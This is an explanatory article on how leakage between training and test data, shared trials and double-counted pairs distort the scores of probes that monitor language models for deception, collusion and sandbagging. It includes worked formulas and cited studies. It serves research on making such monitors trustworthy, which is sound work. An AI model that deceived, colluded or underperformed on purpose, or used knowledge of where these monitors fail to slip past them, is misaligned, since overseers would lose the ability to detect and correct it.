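# Evaluation errors in studies of probe generalisation: leakage between training and test data, shared trials and double-counted pairs

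## What a probe transfer study measures and what counts as one observation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to find out whether the model represents some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model's own reply is a lie. In a probe transfer study, researchers train the probe in one condition (a setting or dataset) and test it in another. If a probe that learned to separate lies from honest answers on trivia questions also separates them in business negotiations, that is evidence that the model represents lying in much the same way in both. Such a study reports test scores, the gaps between them and their error bars. Any of these can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the language model. Most of these reasons concern which rows of data the researchers treated as new and which they counted as separate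 observations.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an updated vector of numbers for every token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In a large model, an activation has several thousand entries, and an individual entry may not mean anything to a human reader.

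The best-studied way to read activations is the linear probe, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define as a logistic regression at a single layer and token. Logistic regression gives every entry of the activation a weight, adds up the weighted entries and adds a constant:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

The sum s is the probe's score. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it into the probability that the row is deceptive. For example, an activation with two entries, x = (1, 1), weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5 give a score of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and a probability of about 0.82. During training, each row's penalty is −ln p if its label is "deceptive" and −ln(1 − p) if its label is "honest". The example row's penalty is therefore 0.20 if it is labelled "deceptive" and 1.70 if it is labelled "honest". Fitting adjusts the weights to make the total penalty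 small.

The weights form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction in the space of activations. An activation's score rises as it moves along that direction and stays the same if it moves at right angles to it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It rescales every entry to mean zero and unit variance, fits a logistic regression that separates colluding from honest agents, and divides the weight vector by its length. The result, which the paper calls a deception direction, gives each new agent one score. For a text with many tokens, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines the linear probe's score as the average of the token scores, which equals the score of the average activation.

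A probe on activations with thousands of entries has thousands of weights. When there are fewer training rows than weights, the probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its success on the training rows is therefore no evidence that it has found a real pattern, which only the test rows can provide.

### AUROC

The usual test score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

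Suppose a test set has four rows. The two deceptive rows score 2.1 and 0.4, the two honest rows 0.9 and −1.3. There are four ways to pair a deceptive row with an honest one:

- 2.1 against 0.9: the deceptive row is higher
- 2.1 against −1.3: the deceptive row is higher
- 0.4 against 0.9: the honest row is higher
- 0.4 against −1.3: the deceptive row is higher

The ranking is right in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half a correct pair. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

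AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 3 to all four scores leaves the AUROC at 0.75, but accuracy with a cut-off at zero falls from three correct rows to two, because every row now lies above the cut-off. This makes AUROC useful in transfer studies, where a change of condition can push all the scores up or down together. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC over accuracy in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* because accuracy depends on a threshold that may be a poor one. However, a good AUROC in a new condition does not show where to set the cut-off there.

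An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe usually scores negative examples above positive ones. In *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a set of tests on five small open models, probes trained on roleplayed lies had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Reversing the sign of the scores would give about 0.73 to 0.84. But knowing to reverse the sign requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and a probe that transfers is supposed to work without them.

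### Cross-validation and the transfer matrix

Within a single condition, researchers have to split their data into training and test sets, and the result from any one split can depend on luck. The post on small models first used a single split and got AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, probably because the test set contained only about 17 honest dialogues.

K-fold cross-validation makes a probe's score depend less on the luck of a single split. As scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* documentation describes it, the procedure divides the data into k parts called folds, trains on k − 1 of them, tests on the remaining one, repeats this until every fold has been the test set, and averages the k scores. With 1,000 rows and five folds, each probe is trained on 800 rows and tested on the other 200. Scikit-learn is the standard Python library for this kind of work, and its plain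 k-fold splitter ignores which rows belong together. A one-line change in the code switches to GroupKFold, which takes a group label for every row and keeps each group in one fold.

Results across conditions fit naturally in a transfer matrix, with one row per training condition and one column per test condition. Diagonal cells hold the scores of probes trained and tested within the same condition, normally by cross-validation. Off-diagonal cells hold the transfer scores. With m conditions there are m diagonal cells and m(m − 1) off-diagonal ones, because training on A and testing on B is a different experiment from the reverse.

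Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built such a matrix for Llama-3.3-70B, with five-fold cross-validation. Their conditions included five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and several kinds of lying. All the diagonal cells were above 0.95, and probes trained on one kind of truth also worked well on the others. In "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on this condition scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, but a single probe trained on all the conditions did well on all of them. A low cell therefore shows that the probe trained on that source condition failed on that target, but the model may still have a direction common to both.

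The gap between a diagonal and an off-diagonal cell needs similar care, because conditions differ in how much there is for a probe to find. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, demonstrated this on small transformers that combine the results of several simulated studies, a task where the best score any method could reach (the ceiling) can be calculated. When the data shifted, the probe's R², the share of variance it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the R² available from simple inputs alone (the floor) rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the shift, or (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01), and 82% after it. The drop in R² alone would have suggested that the representation had degraded. Researchers who work with real language models rarely know the ceiling, so they cannot attribute a gap in the matrix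 to the model alone.

### Why a probe has to work on unlike cases

Researchers began to call for transfer tests after early truth probes failed to generalise. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), and Azaria and Mitchell (2023) applied the method to the truth of statements in language models. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes can fail on simple negations. A probe that accepts "Paris is in France" but misclassifies "Paris is not in Italy" has learned something that correlated with truth in its training data, rather than truth itself.

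Anyone who wants to monitor a deployed model needs probes that transfer, because nobody has labelled examples of a deception that has not happened yet. The best-known claim of such transfer is in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on instructed lies and simple roleplay, and report AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on evaluation sets that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. During that work, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

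Later results on deception vary widely. The post on small models used three of the datasets from the 2025 study and got a mean AUROC of 0.468 over 30 cross-dataset tests, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 within a dataset. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole models as lie detectors instead of using probes. These detectors reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data and 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. By contrast, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained more elaborate probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 families of data and reached 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent pursues a hidden side task.

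These findings need not conflict. The models in the post had 1 to 9 billion parameters and were given answers that a 70-billion-parameter model had written, while the SHADE-Arena result comes from a far larger model and much broader training data. Finding out which of these differences matters requires comparing scores across studies, which only works if the scores measure what they appear to measure.

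### The unit that must be new

A test score estimates how well a probe would do on new cases, so it is meaningful only once the researchers have defined what counts as new. A new case could be another turn in a conversation that is partly in the training data, a different conversation, a scenario that appears nowhere in the training data, or a new condition. The researchers have to keep whatever they claim is new entirely out of training.

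*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four people and one measurement, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person supplies ten records. If the researchers split the forty records at random, the training data include labelled records from the same people as the test data, and the classifier gets everything right. If they hold out one whole person at a time, it misclassifies the slow healthy walker and the fast patient, and accuracy is about 50%. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but the 100% measures how well the classifier recognises these four people again, not how well it would diagnose a fifth. The paper does allow records from the same person in both training and test data, provided the split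 follows time and the aim is to predict the later course of a patient already in the training data.

Probe scores change in the same way. *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* describes a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that detects agents instructed to collude. Its AUROC was roughly 0.60 to 0.66 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.55 to 0.60 when whole scenarios were held out. The drop is small, but measured between the midpoints of these ranges, it removes about two fifths of the probe's margin over chance (0.50).

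The unit also decides how much evidence there is. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people amount to 30 units when the claim is about new people. For groups of roughly equal size they give an approximation to the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same precision:

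N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of rows, m the number of rows per group and ρ the correlation between rows in the same group. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.6, the 600 segments carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Since ρ is rarely known precisely, Baygin and colleagues think it safer to use the number of groups as the sample size.

Some probe studies already treat a whole question or episode as one observation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) splits its data by question and resamples whole questions for its confidence intervals. It does so after a random split put related rows in both the training and test data, which inflated earlier results. Hollinsworth and colleagues score single steps of an agent's work but resample entire episodes. M. A. Little argued in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb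 et al*, a reply to Saeb and colleagues, that splitting by the right unit does not solve every problem.

### A running example

As an invented example, a study has 100 negotiation items, each describing a deal and what each side knows about it. In 50 items, the instructions require both parties to misstate a fact, and these items are labelled "deceptive". The other 50 are labelled "honest". Two copies of one model play the two parties, and each speaks five times. The researchers run every item once in each of four conditions, A to D, which differ in how the instructions frame the task. An item keeps its label in all four conditions.

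A trial is one run of one item in one condition. The researchers save one activation per turn, so each trial yields 10 rows, each condition 1,000 and the whole study 4,000. Those 4,000 rows come from 400 trials, which cover 100 items and four conditions. The transfer matrix has four diagonal cells and 12 ordered transfer tests. The 12 tests are not 12 independent results, because they come from only six pairs of conditions.

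All rows from the same item have the same label. An AUROC for condition A compares 500 deceptive rows with 500 honest ones, which makes 250,000 pairs of rows but only 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of items. By the formula above, the 1,000 rows are equivalent to 1,000 independent observations if turns in the same trial are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), about 156 if ρ is 0.6, and 100 if the ten turns are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

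Within a single condition, each item runs once, so holding out trials is the same as holding out items. But if a probe is trained on all of condition A and tested on all of condition B, the training and test sets share every item even though they share no trials.

| The probe is supposed to work on | What must stay out of training | Units in the example |
|---|---|---|
| further turns of a known negotiation | the test rows | 1,000 rows per condition, closely related in tens |
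| new items in the same condition | every row of the test items | 100 items |
| known items in a new condition | every row of the target condition | 100 items, for one chosen pair of conditions |
| new items in a new condition | every row of the target condition, and the test items in all conditions | 100 items, for one chosen pair of conditions |
| new conditions in general | every row of the target condition, and the test items if those are to be new as well | 4 conditions |

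### The errors and the numbers they distort

Each error below either uses a unit of observation that doesn't match the claim or leaks information about the test data in some other way. Not all of these errors raise the probe's measured accuracy. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a random split of near-identical examples with opposite labels gave an accuracy of 0.244 at one layer, far below chance, while a split by example gave 0.56.

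| Shared or miscounted | Reported number that suffers |
|---|---|
| Rows from one trial in both training and test data | Score within a condition: too high. The gap to other conditions looks too large |
| Two near-identical examples with opposite labels, one in training and one in test | Score: often too low, sometimes below chance |
| The same items in the source and the target condition | Transfer score: can be too high. The gap then looks too small |
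| Test data that helped to choose the layer, the scaling or the settings | Score: usually too high |
| Two agents from one conversation, counted as two observations | Error bar: usually too narrow |
| Pairs of conditions with a member in common, counted as independent | Error bar on any average or correlation over pairs: usually too narrow |
| Overlapping folds and repeated seeds, counted as fresh samples | Error bar: too narrow |
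| A surface cue that goes with the label in source and target alike | Score: correct as a number, but too high as a measure of the concept |

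## Rows from the same trial in both training and test data

Researchers who train probes usually collect several activations per trial. They save one for every token of an answer or every turn of a conversation, run the same prompt several times, or write paraphrases and template copies of one statement. This adds rows to the dataset but no new trials. If they then assign each row to training or test at random (a row-wise split), almost every test row shares a trial with rows in the training data.

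In the running example, each condition has 100 negotiations of ten turns. When five-fold cross-validation splits the data by row, each test turn has about seven other turns from the same negotiation in the training data, all with the same label as the test turn. The probe can classify the test turn correctly by matching it to those turns, even if the activations contain no information about deception. This trial-level leakage raises the scores on the diagonal of the transfer matrix.

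### How a probe comes to recognise a trial

Rows from the same trial resemble each other because they share content. The ten turns of a negotiation share names, goods and prices. Each token's activation also depends on the text before it, so an activation late in the conversation still reflects how the conversation began. Paraphrases share their subject matter, and template copies share most of their words. When two rows come from exactly the same text, their activations are identical, so putting one in the training data and the other in the test data means testing the probe on a copy of a training row.

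A probe with thousands of weights can use any of these details. Suppose that negotiation 17 is about a used boat and has the label "deceptive". During training, the probe learns positive weights for features of the activations that are specific to boats. Those weights help it classify the remaining turns of negotiation 17, but they don't help with a new, honest conversation about boats and can make the probe label it deceptive.

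The shortcut works only when rows resemble each other and share a label. Most probe datasets on deception meet both conditions, because researchers usually label a whole conversation or scenario and copy that label to every row they extract from it.

### How large the effect can be when there is nothing to find

The effect is easiest to calculate for data with no real signal. Let trial i have a vector u_i and a label y_i of +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss. Every row from the trial is u_i plus noise, which we ignore at first. The trial vectors are independent and vary in D directions, with mean zero and variance 1 in each.

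A very simple probe multiplies every training vector by its label and adds up the results:

w = y₁u₁ + y₂u₂ + … + y_N·u_N

With equally many trials in each class, this direction runs from the average negative trial to the average positive one. Now the probe scores a further row from trial i, one of the N trials it has already seen:

w·u_i = y_i‖u_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} y_j(u_j·u_i)

The first term is the squared length of u_i, which is about D, multiplied by the sign of the correct label. It appears only because trial i was in the training data. The sum that follows has one term for each of the other N − 1 trials. Each term has mean zero and variance D, so the sum has a standard deviation of about √((N − 1)D). Scores therefore centre on +D for positive rows and −D for negative rows, with the same spread around each.

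A standard formula turns this into an AUROC. For scores that follow a normal distribution with equal spread in both classes, Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give a result equivalent to

AUROC = Φ(difference between the class means / (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two scores and each brings its own random variation. Inserting the means and the spread gives

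AUROC ≈ Φ(2D / √(2(N − 1)D)) = Φ(√2·√(D/(N − 1)))

For D = N = 100, the AUROC is Φ(√2 × √(100/99)) = Φ(1.421) = 0.92. The score of a row from a new trial has no term with the row's own squared length, so it is equally likely to be high or low whatever the label, and the AUROC is 0.5. A study of 100 trials could therefore report an AUROC of 0.92 for a property assigned at random.

The calculation assumes that the two scores in each comparison are independent and that all trial vectors have the same length. Without those assumptions, N − 1 becomes roughly N + 2, and the result is still 0.92. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so for them D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. This can be far smaller than the number of entries in an activation.

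The formula assumes that rows are noiseless and that every trial has the same weight in training. Neither assumption holds exactly in the running example. Random folds leave the test row's own trial with slightly fewer training rows than the others, and turns from one negotiation are similar but not identical. This row noise matters more than the unequal weights. If the correlation between turns from the same negotiation is 0.6 and D is again 100, the AUROC is about 0.82.

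Logistic regression can memorise better than this simple sum. With more weights than trials, it can normally fit every trial's label, and if there is little noise, it then ranks the siblings perfectly.

More trials reduce the problem. With 1,000 trials and D still 100, the formula gives 0.67. Saving more rows per trial makes the problem worse, because the noise averages out and the probe learns each trial's vector more precisely. Repeating the split with other random seeds does not help, because a row-wise score can be very stable and still entirely spurious. Baygin and colleagues point out that repetition reduces the variation around the estimate, but the estimate still measures the wrong quantity.

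### A probe for odd and even numbers

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, provides an unusually clean demonstration on language models. One of Leong's control tests used a deliberately meaningless label. It divided a list of instructions, which Leong calls directives, into two classes by whether their position in the list was odd or even. The test had 120 rows, but only 60 distinct texts, some of which contained the same directive in a different wording. An earlier version had used row-wise folds. In October 2026 Leong extracted the activations again and scored the probes under four ways of splitting the data. These were the AUROCs at a middle layer:

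| How the data were split | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Each row at random | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Copies of the same text kept together | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Whole pairs of wordings held out | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Whole directives held out | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Nobody would expect a language model to represent whether an instruction is odd-numbered in a researcher's list. As Leong concludes, the probe had learned to identify the individual directives. The remaining AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.60 are compatible with chance, because a formula that Hai and Li use for a probe without any signal gives a standard deviation of 0.075 for 30 positive and 30 negative texts, even if all the texts are independent.

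Keeping identical texts on the same side of the split barely changed the result, because different texts with the same directive still appeared in both training and test data. Removing duplicates, a common precaution, would still have left a worthless probe with an AUROC of 0.99. The data has to be split by the unit that determines the label, which in this test was the directive.

Leong also replaced the activations with pure noise and got 0.48 to 0.51 under all four schemes, which shows that the software and the folds did not create a signal by themselves. This test cannot rule out trial-level leakage, because with independent noise, rows from the same trial share no component (u_i in the derivation) for the probe to memorise.

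The same data allow a rough test of the formula. Leong repeated the odd-even test after reducing the activations to ten dimensions, and the row-wise AUROC fell to 0.75 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama. With D = 10, the formula predicts 0.72 for 60 separate units and 0.80 for 30. Some texts share a directive, so there must be fewer than 60 directives, and the prediction is about right. This agreement is only limited support for the formula, because the ten dimensions do not have equal variance.

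For comparison, Leong tested a label that did correspond to a difference in the text. The two classes used different words in a field describing the authority behind the instruction. That probe stayed at 0.96 or above with whole directives or wordings held out. Leong concludes only that the wording is decodable, not that the model represents authority. But under the row-wise split on Qwen, the probes for this label and the meaningless one had both scored 1.00, so those scores alone could not show which label corresponded to a real difference.

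### When the leak makes little difference

Leakage does not always change the score much. To see when it does, add a real signal to the derivation. Positive trials now shift by a vector m and negative trials by −m, and s is the length of m. The summed direction becomes N·m plus the old sum. For a new trial, the scores centre on ±N·s² with a standard deviation of about √(N²s² + ND). A sibling of a training trial has the same spread, but its scores centre on ±(N·s² + D), because the memorised part comes on top. Applying the AUROC formula and simplifying gives

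new trial: AUROC ≈ Φ(√2·s² / √(s² + D/N))

sibling of a training trial: AUROC ≈ Φ(√2·√(s² + D/N))

With D = N = 100, the results are as follows:

| Strength of the real signal, s | AUROC on new trials | AUROC on siblings | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.005 |

Leakage inflates scores most when the signal is weak or absent, which is also when researchers most need a trustworthy score. When s² is much larger than D/N, the real signal alone is enough for a high score, so leakage can add little.

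The row for s = 0.5 also shows how a row-wise split can distort a transfer study. Suppose that the signal is exactly the same in two conditions and that the second condition contains only new trials. Testing on unseen trials gives 0.62 both within and across conditions. A row-wise split raises the within-condition score to 0.94 but leaves the transfer score at 0.62. The gap of 0.32 comes entirely from the split, but the researchers would report it as a loss in transfer and might conclude that the model represents deception differently in the new condition.

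Leakage is also harmless if the label varies within the group. If a trial supplies equally many training rows of each class, its vector enters the sum as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign and cancels out. Recognising the trial then says nothing about the label. (If the balance is upset because one row of a pair is in the test set, the score can even fall below chance, a problem that the next section takes up.)

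An experiment in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) had both protections. The researchers trained probes to detect whether an earlier step in an arithmetic problem contained an error. Their dataset has 1,400 worked solutions to 500 problems, with one error-free solution and one to three solutions containing an error for each problem. They tested five model variants from the Qwen and Llama families, first with ordinary folds and then with all versions of a problem in the same fold.

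| Model | Ordinary folds | Grouped by problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0.991 | 0.994 |

No difference exceeds 0.003, and the grouped score is higher in four of the five cases. Goel and colleagues can fairly say that memorised problems do not explain their result. However, the comparison is not evidence that row-wise splits are generally safe, because the scores are so close to 1 that leakage could hardly have inflated them, and knowing the problem would not have revealed the label.

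Hai and Li's study better separates the two protections, the dataset's design and scores already close to the maximum. They trained probes on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large to recognise a demographic attribute from sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", so the same contexts occur with both labels. In one version, only 30% of the sentences contained a marker of the attribute, and by their own formula no probe could then exceed about 0.755. Although this left ample room for inflated scores, ordinary cross-validation raised the AUROC by no more than 0.011. The dataset's design must therefore have prevented most of the inflation. Hai and Li warn that text from natural sources is not guaranteed to have this protection.

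*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a leak that did not affect its conclusion. The study compares models fine-tuned on correct answers with models fine-tuned on plausible wrong ones. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more models on random data unrelated to honesty and trained a probe to tell their activations apart. Identical or nearly identical activations had appeared in both training and test folds. With grouped folds, the control probe still reached 0.99 to 1.00, so fine-tuning itself did leave a strong trace. For the main probe, where each question had an honest and a dishonest answer, grouping by question lowered the AUROC by at most 0.0192.

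### Earlier evidence from brain recordings

Neuroscientists had encountered the same problem in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A recording lasts several minutes, and researchers usually cut it into segments of a few seconds to have enough examples for a neural network. Each segment reflects the person as well as any disease, so randomly splitting the segments between training and test data can cause the same error as in Saeb and colleagues' walking-speed example.

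Brookshire and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured the effect of this leakage using network designs from published studies. They first took recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's disease and 49 people who complained of memory problems but showed no measurable impairment, and divided them into two-second segments. When they split the data by segment, the network classified 99.8% of the test segments correctly. When they held out whole people instead, using the same recordings and network design, accuracy fell to 53.0%, with a confidence interval of 43.1% to 64.8% that includes chance accuracy.

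In their other experiment, they trained a network to detect epileptic seizures in recordings from 14 patients. Accuracy was 79.1% with a split by segment and 65.1% with whole patients held out, a loss of 14 points compared with 47 in the Alzheimer's experiment. Brookshire and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to every patient having segments both with and without a seizure, which meant the network could not attach one label to each person. Some leakage remained possible because several segments can come from the same seizure, and because a seizure may look different in each patient. Labels that vary within a group therefore reduce the problem but do not always remove it.

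These figures come from two datasets, but the practice was widespread. Brookshire and colleagues reviewed 63 deep learning studies of EEG, and only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. They also expect the bias to grow with fewer participants and with models that are better at learning individual patterns. The derivation above gives the same result, since the inflated score rises with D and falls with N.

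The effect of how the data are split also depends on the classifier. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* compares several ways of forming the folds in research on devices that infer a user's mental state from EEG. Accuracy differed between them by up to 12.7% for a classifier based on distances and by up to 30.4% for a linear classifier on spatially filtered signals. Researchers therefore cannot use a correction factor from one study to correct the scores of another.

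Baygin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a constructed example in which 30 people contribute 20 EEG segments each. Splitting by segment produces 18 errors in 600 predictions (97.0% accuracy), while holding out one person at a time produces 174 errors (71.0%). They chose these counts by hand, so the 26-point difference isn't evidence of how large the effect usually is. A second invented example has only two rows per group, the left and right eyes of 200 patients, and accuracy falls from 95.0% to 81.5% when both eyes of each patient are kept on the same side of the split. Even one related row in the training data can inflate accuracy if it closely resembles the test row.

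### Finding the leak and closing it

The most direct check for this leakage is to run the same probe with row-wise folds and with grouped folds, then compare the scores. Hai and Li call the difference a leakage meter, and measuring it takes only one extra run on saved activations. A large drop means that the row-wise score relied at least partly on having rows from the same group in both training and test data. A small drop is reassuring only if the groups are the right ones. In Leong's test, grouping by text lowered Qwen's score by 0.01 and missed a leak that added more than 0.4.

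A common alternative is to shuffle the labels and confirm that the probe falls to chance. Zolfaghari reports scores of 0.495 to 0.500 with shuffled labels. But if researchers shuffle the label of each row separately, this check cannot reveal trial-level leakage. Rows from the same trial then have conflicting labels, so identifying the trial no longer helps to predict the label, and the probe drops to 0.5 even if leakage produced the entire original score.

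White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, used a better version. They randomly selected half the trials in each class and moved all the samples from those trials to the opposite class. This removes any true difference between the classes, but samples from the same trial still share a label. If a row-wise split then gives an AUROC of 0.8, the probe can only have reached that score by recognising trials. In the running example, the researchers would swap the labels on all ten turns of 25 deceptive and 25 honest negotiations, and repeat this with many random selections. Leong's division into odd and even directives works in much the same way.

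Researchers prevent this leakage by recording which trial, item and template each row came from and using the appropriate identifier as the group when they split the data. This usually adds no computing time, because five grouped folds require fitting five probes, the same number as five ordinary folds. Scikit-learn's StratifiedGroupKFold keeps each group in a single fold and tries to give every fold a similar mix of classes.

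In a crossed design, where every directive appears in several wordings and every wording with several directives, grouping all rows that share either one may put the whole dataset in a single group. Leong held out directives in one test and wordings in another. A stricter method is to choose some directives and some wordings for the test set and discard every training row that contains any of them. Both are then new in the same test, but the training set is smaller.

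### Whether grouped splits are too strict

Some researchers object that grouped splits underestimate accuracy. In an EEG study where the true accuracy was known, White and Power found that ordinary cross-validation overestimated it by up to 25%, while block-wise cross-validation, which keeps neighbouring samples together, underestimated it by up to 11%. The grouped score had the smaller maximum error in this study, but it is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

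One reason is that a grouped split trains the probe on fewer trials than the researchers have. For s = 1 and D = 100, the formula for new trials gives an AUROC of 0.84 when the probe is trained on all 100 trials. Five-fold grouped cross-validation trains each probe on 80 trials, which gives 0.83, and two-fold trains each on 50, which gives 0.79. The row-wise score in the same situation is 0.98. The grouped underestimate is smaller than the row-wise overestimate and shrinks with more folds. It will be larger in a study with ten or fifteen trials, where each one covers a large part of the variation.

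Pooling the scores of all folds before calculating one AUROC can also push a probe without any signal below 0.5. Suppose that one fold happens to contain 12 deceptive and 8 honest negotiations, which leaves 38 deceptive and 42 honest ones for training. The probe's constant then shifts slightly towards "honest" for a test fold that is mostly deceptive, and such shifts lower the pooled AUROC. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the AUROC within each fold and averaging the results, since a constant shift does not alter the ranking within a fold. Balancing the classes in each fold also helps.

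The more fundamental dispute is about what the score should estimate. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 models on three tasks and recommend holding out whole people, except when a brain-computer interface is calibrated for its user. In that case, labelled recordings from the user are available before the device goes into use, so a split within that person's data is acceptable. Holding out the user would instead estimate performance without calibration, which is not how the device will be used. A model for diagnosing Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease will be used on new patients whose diagnosis is unknown, so all of a person's recordings must stay on the same side of the split.

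A row-wise split suits a researcher who has labelled some turns in each of 100 conversations and wants a probe to label the rest. A probe that monitors a deployed model will run on conversations with no labelled turns, so researchers must at least hold out whole conversations when they test it.

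## Matched examples with opposite labels split between training and test

The related rows in the previous section usually shared a label, and splitting them between training and test made scores too high. Many probe datasets also contain matched pairs of rows with opposite labels, such as activations recorded for an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. When a row-wise split puts one member of a pair in training and the other in test, the score falls, sometimes far below chance.

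### What matched pairs are for

A probe trained on unrelated honest and deceptive texts can often separate them by topic, length or style. Matched pairs remove many of these shortcuts. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words from each of 306 true statements, so that each could still end truthfully or falsely. Each unfinished sentence appears once after a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) describing an honest assistant, and once after a prompt describing a deceptive one. The probe reads only the activations of the unfinished sentence, which has the same wording in both versions.

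The simple probe from the previous section shows why this helps. It multiplies each training row by its label (+1 or −1) and adds up the results. Let u be what the two activations of a pair have in common, so that the deceptive row is u + m and the honest row is u − m. A complete pair adds (u + m) − (u − m) = 2m to the probe's direction, which is the difference between the deceptive and honest rows, and u cancels out. If only one member of the pair is in the training data, u stays in the sum, with the sign of that member's label.

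### How a missing twin reverses the score

Suppose three questions, A, B and C, each have one honest and one deceptive answer, giving six rows of activations with four entries each. The first three entries identify the question, and the last carries the real signal, which is +0.5 for deceptive answers and −0.5 for honest ones. A row-wise split puts two of the six rows in the test set.

| Row | Activation | Label | Side |
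|---|---|---|---|
| A, deceptive | (2, 0, 0, 0.5) | +1 | test |
| A, honest | (2, 0, 0, −0.5) | −1 | training |
| B, deceptive | (0, 2, 0, 0.5) | +1 | training |
| B, honest | (0, 2, 0, −0.5) | −1 | test |
| C, deceptive | (0, 0, 2, 0.5) | +1 | training |
| C, honest | (0, 0, 2, −0.5) | −1 | training |

Multiplying the four training rows by their labels and adding them gives w = (−2, 2, 0, 2). The deceptive A row scores 2 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = −3, and the honest B row scores 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. The AUROC is 0, although the last entry alone separates the classes perfectly. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training row would also get both wrong, because the nearest row is the twin, which has the opposite label. If the researchers hold out both A rows instead, w becomes (0, 0, 0, 2), and the A rows correctly score +1 and −1.

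More training data weakens the effect. Each training row moves a test row's score by 0.25 in the right direction through the last entry, while the test row's twin moves it by 4 in the wrong direction through the question entries. The net shift is therefore in the right direction once there are more than 16 training rows.

Activations of different questions also overlap in practice, which adds noise. The previous section's approximation allows for this, with N training rows, D effective dimensions and a real signal of strength s. Suppose that every training row comes from a different pair and every test row has its twin in training. What the probe has memorised then counts against the correct label:

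twin in training: AUROC ≈ Φ(√2·(s² − D/N) / √(s² + D/N))

If the training data contain only complete pairs, the shared parts cancel, and the result for new pairs is

new pair: AUROC ≈ Φ(√2·s)

With D = N = 100, the results are as follows:

| Strength of the real signal, s | New pairs | Twins in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.97 |

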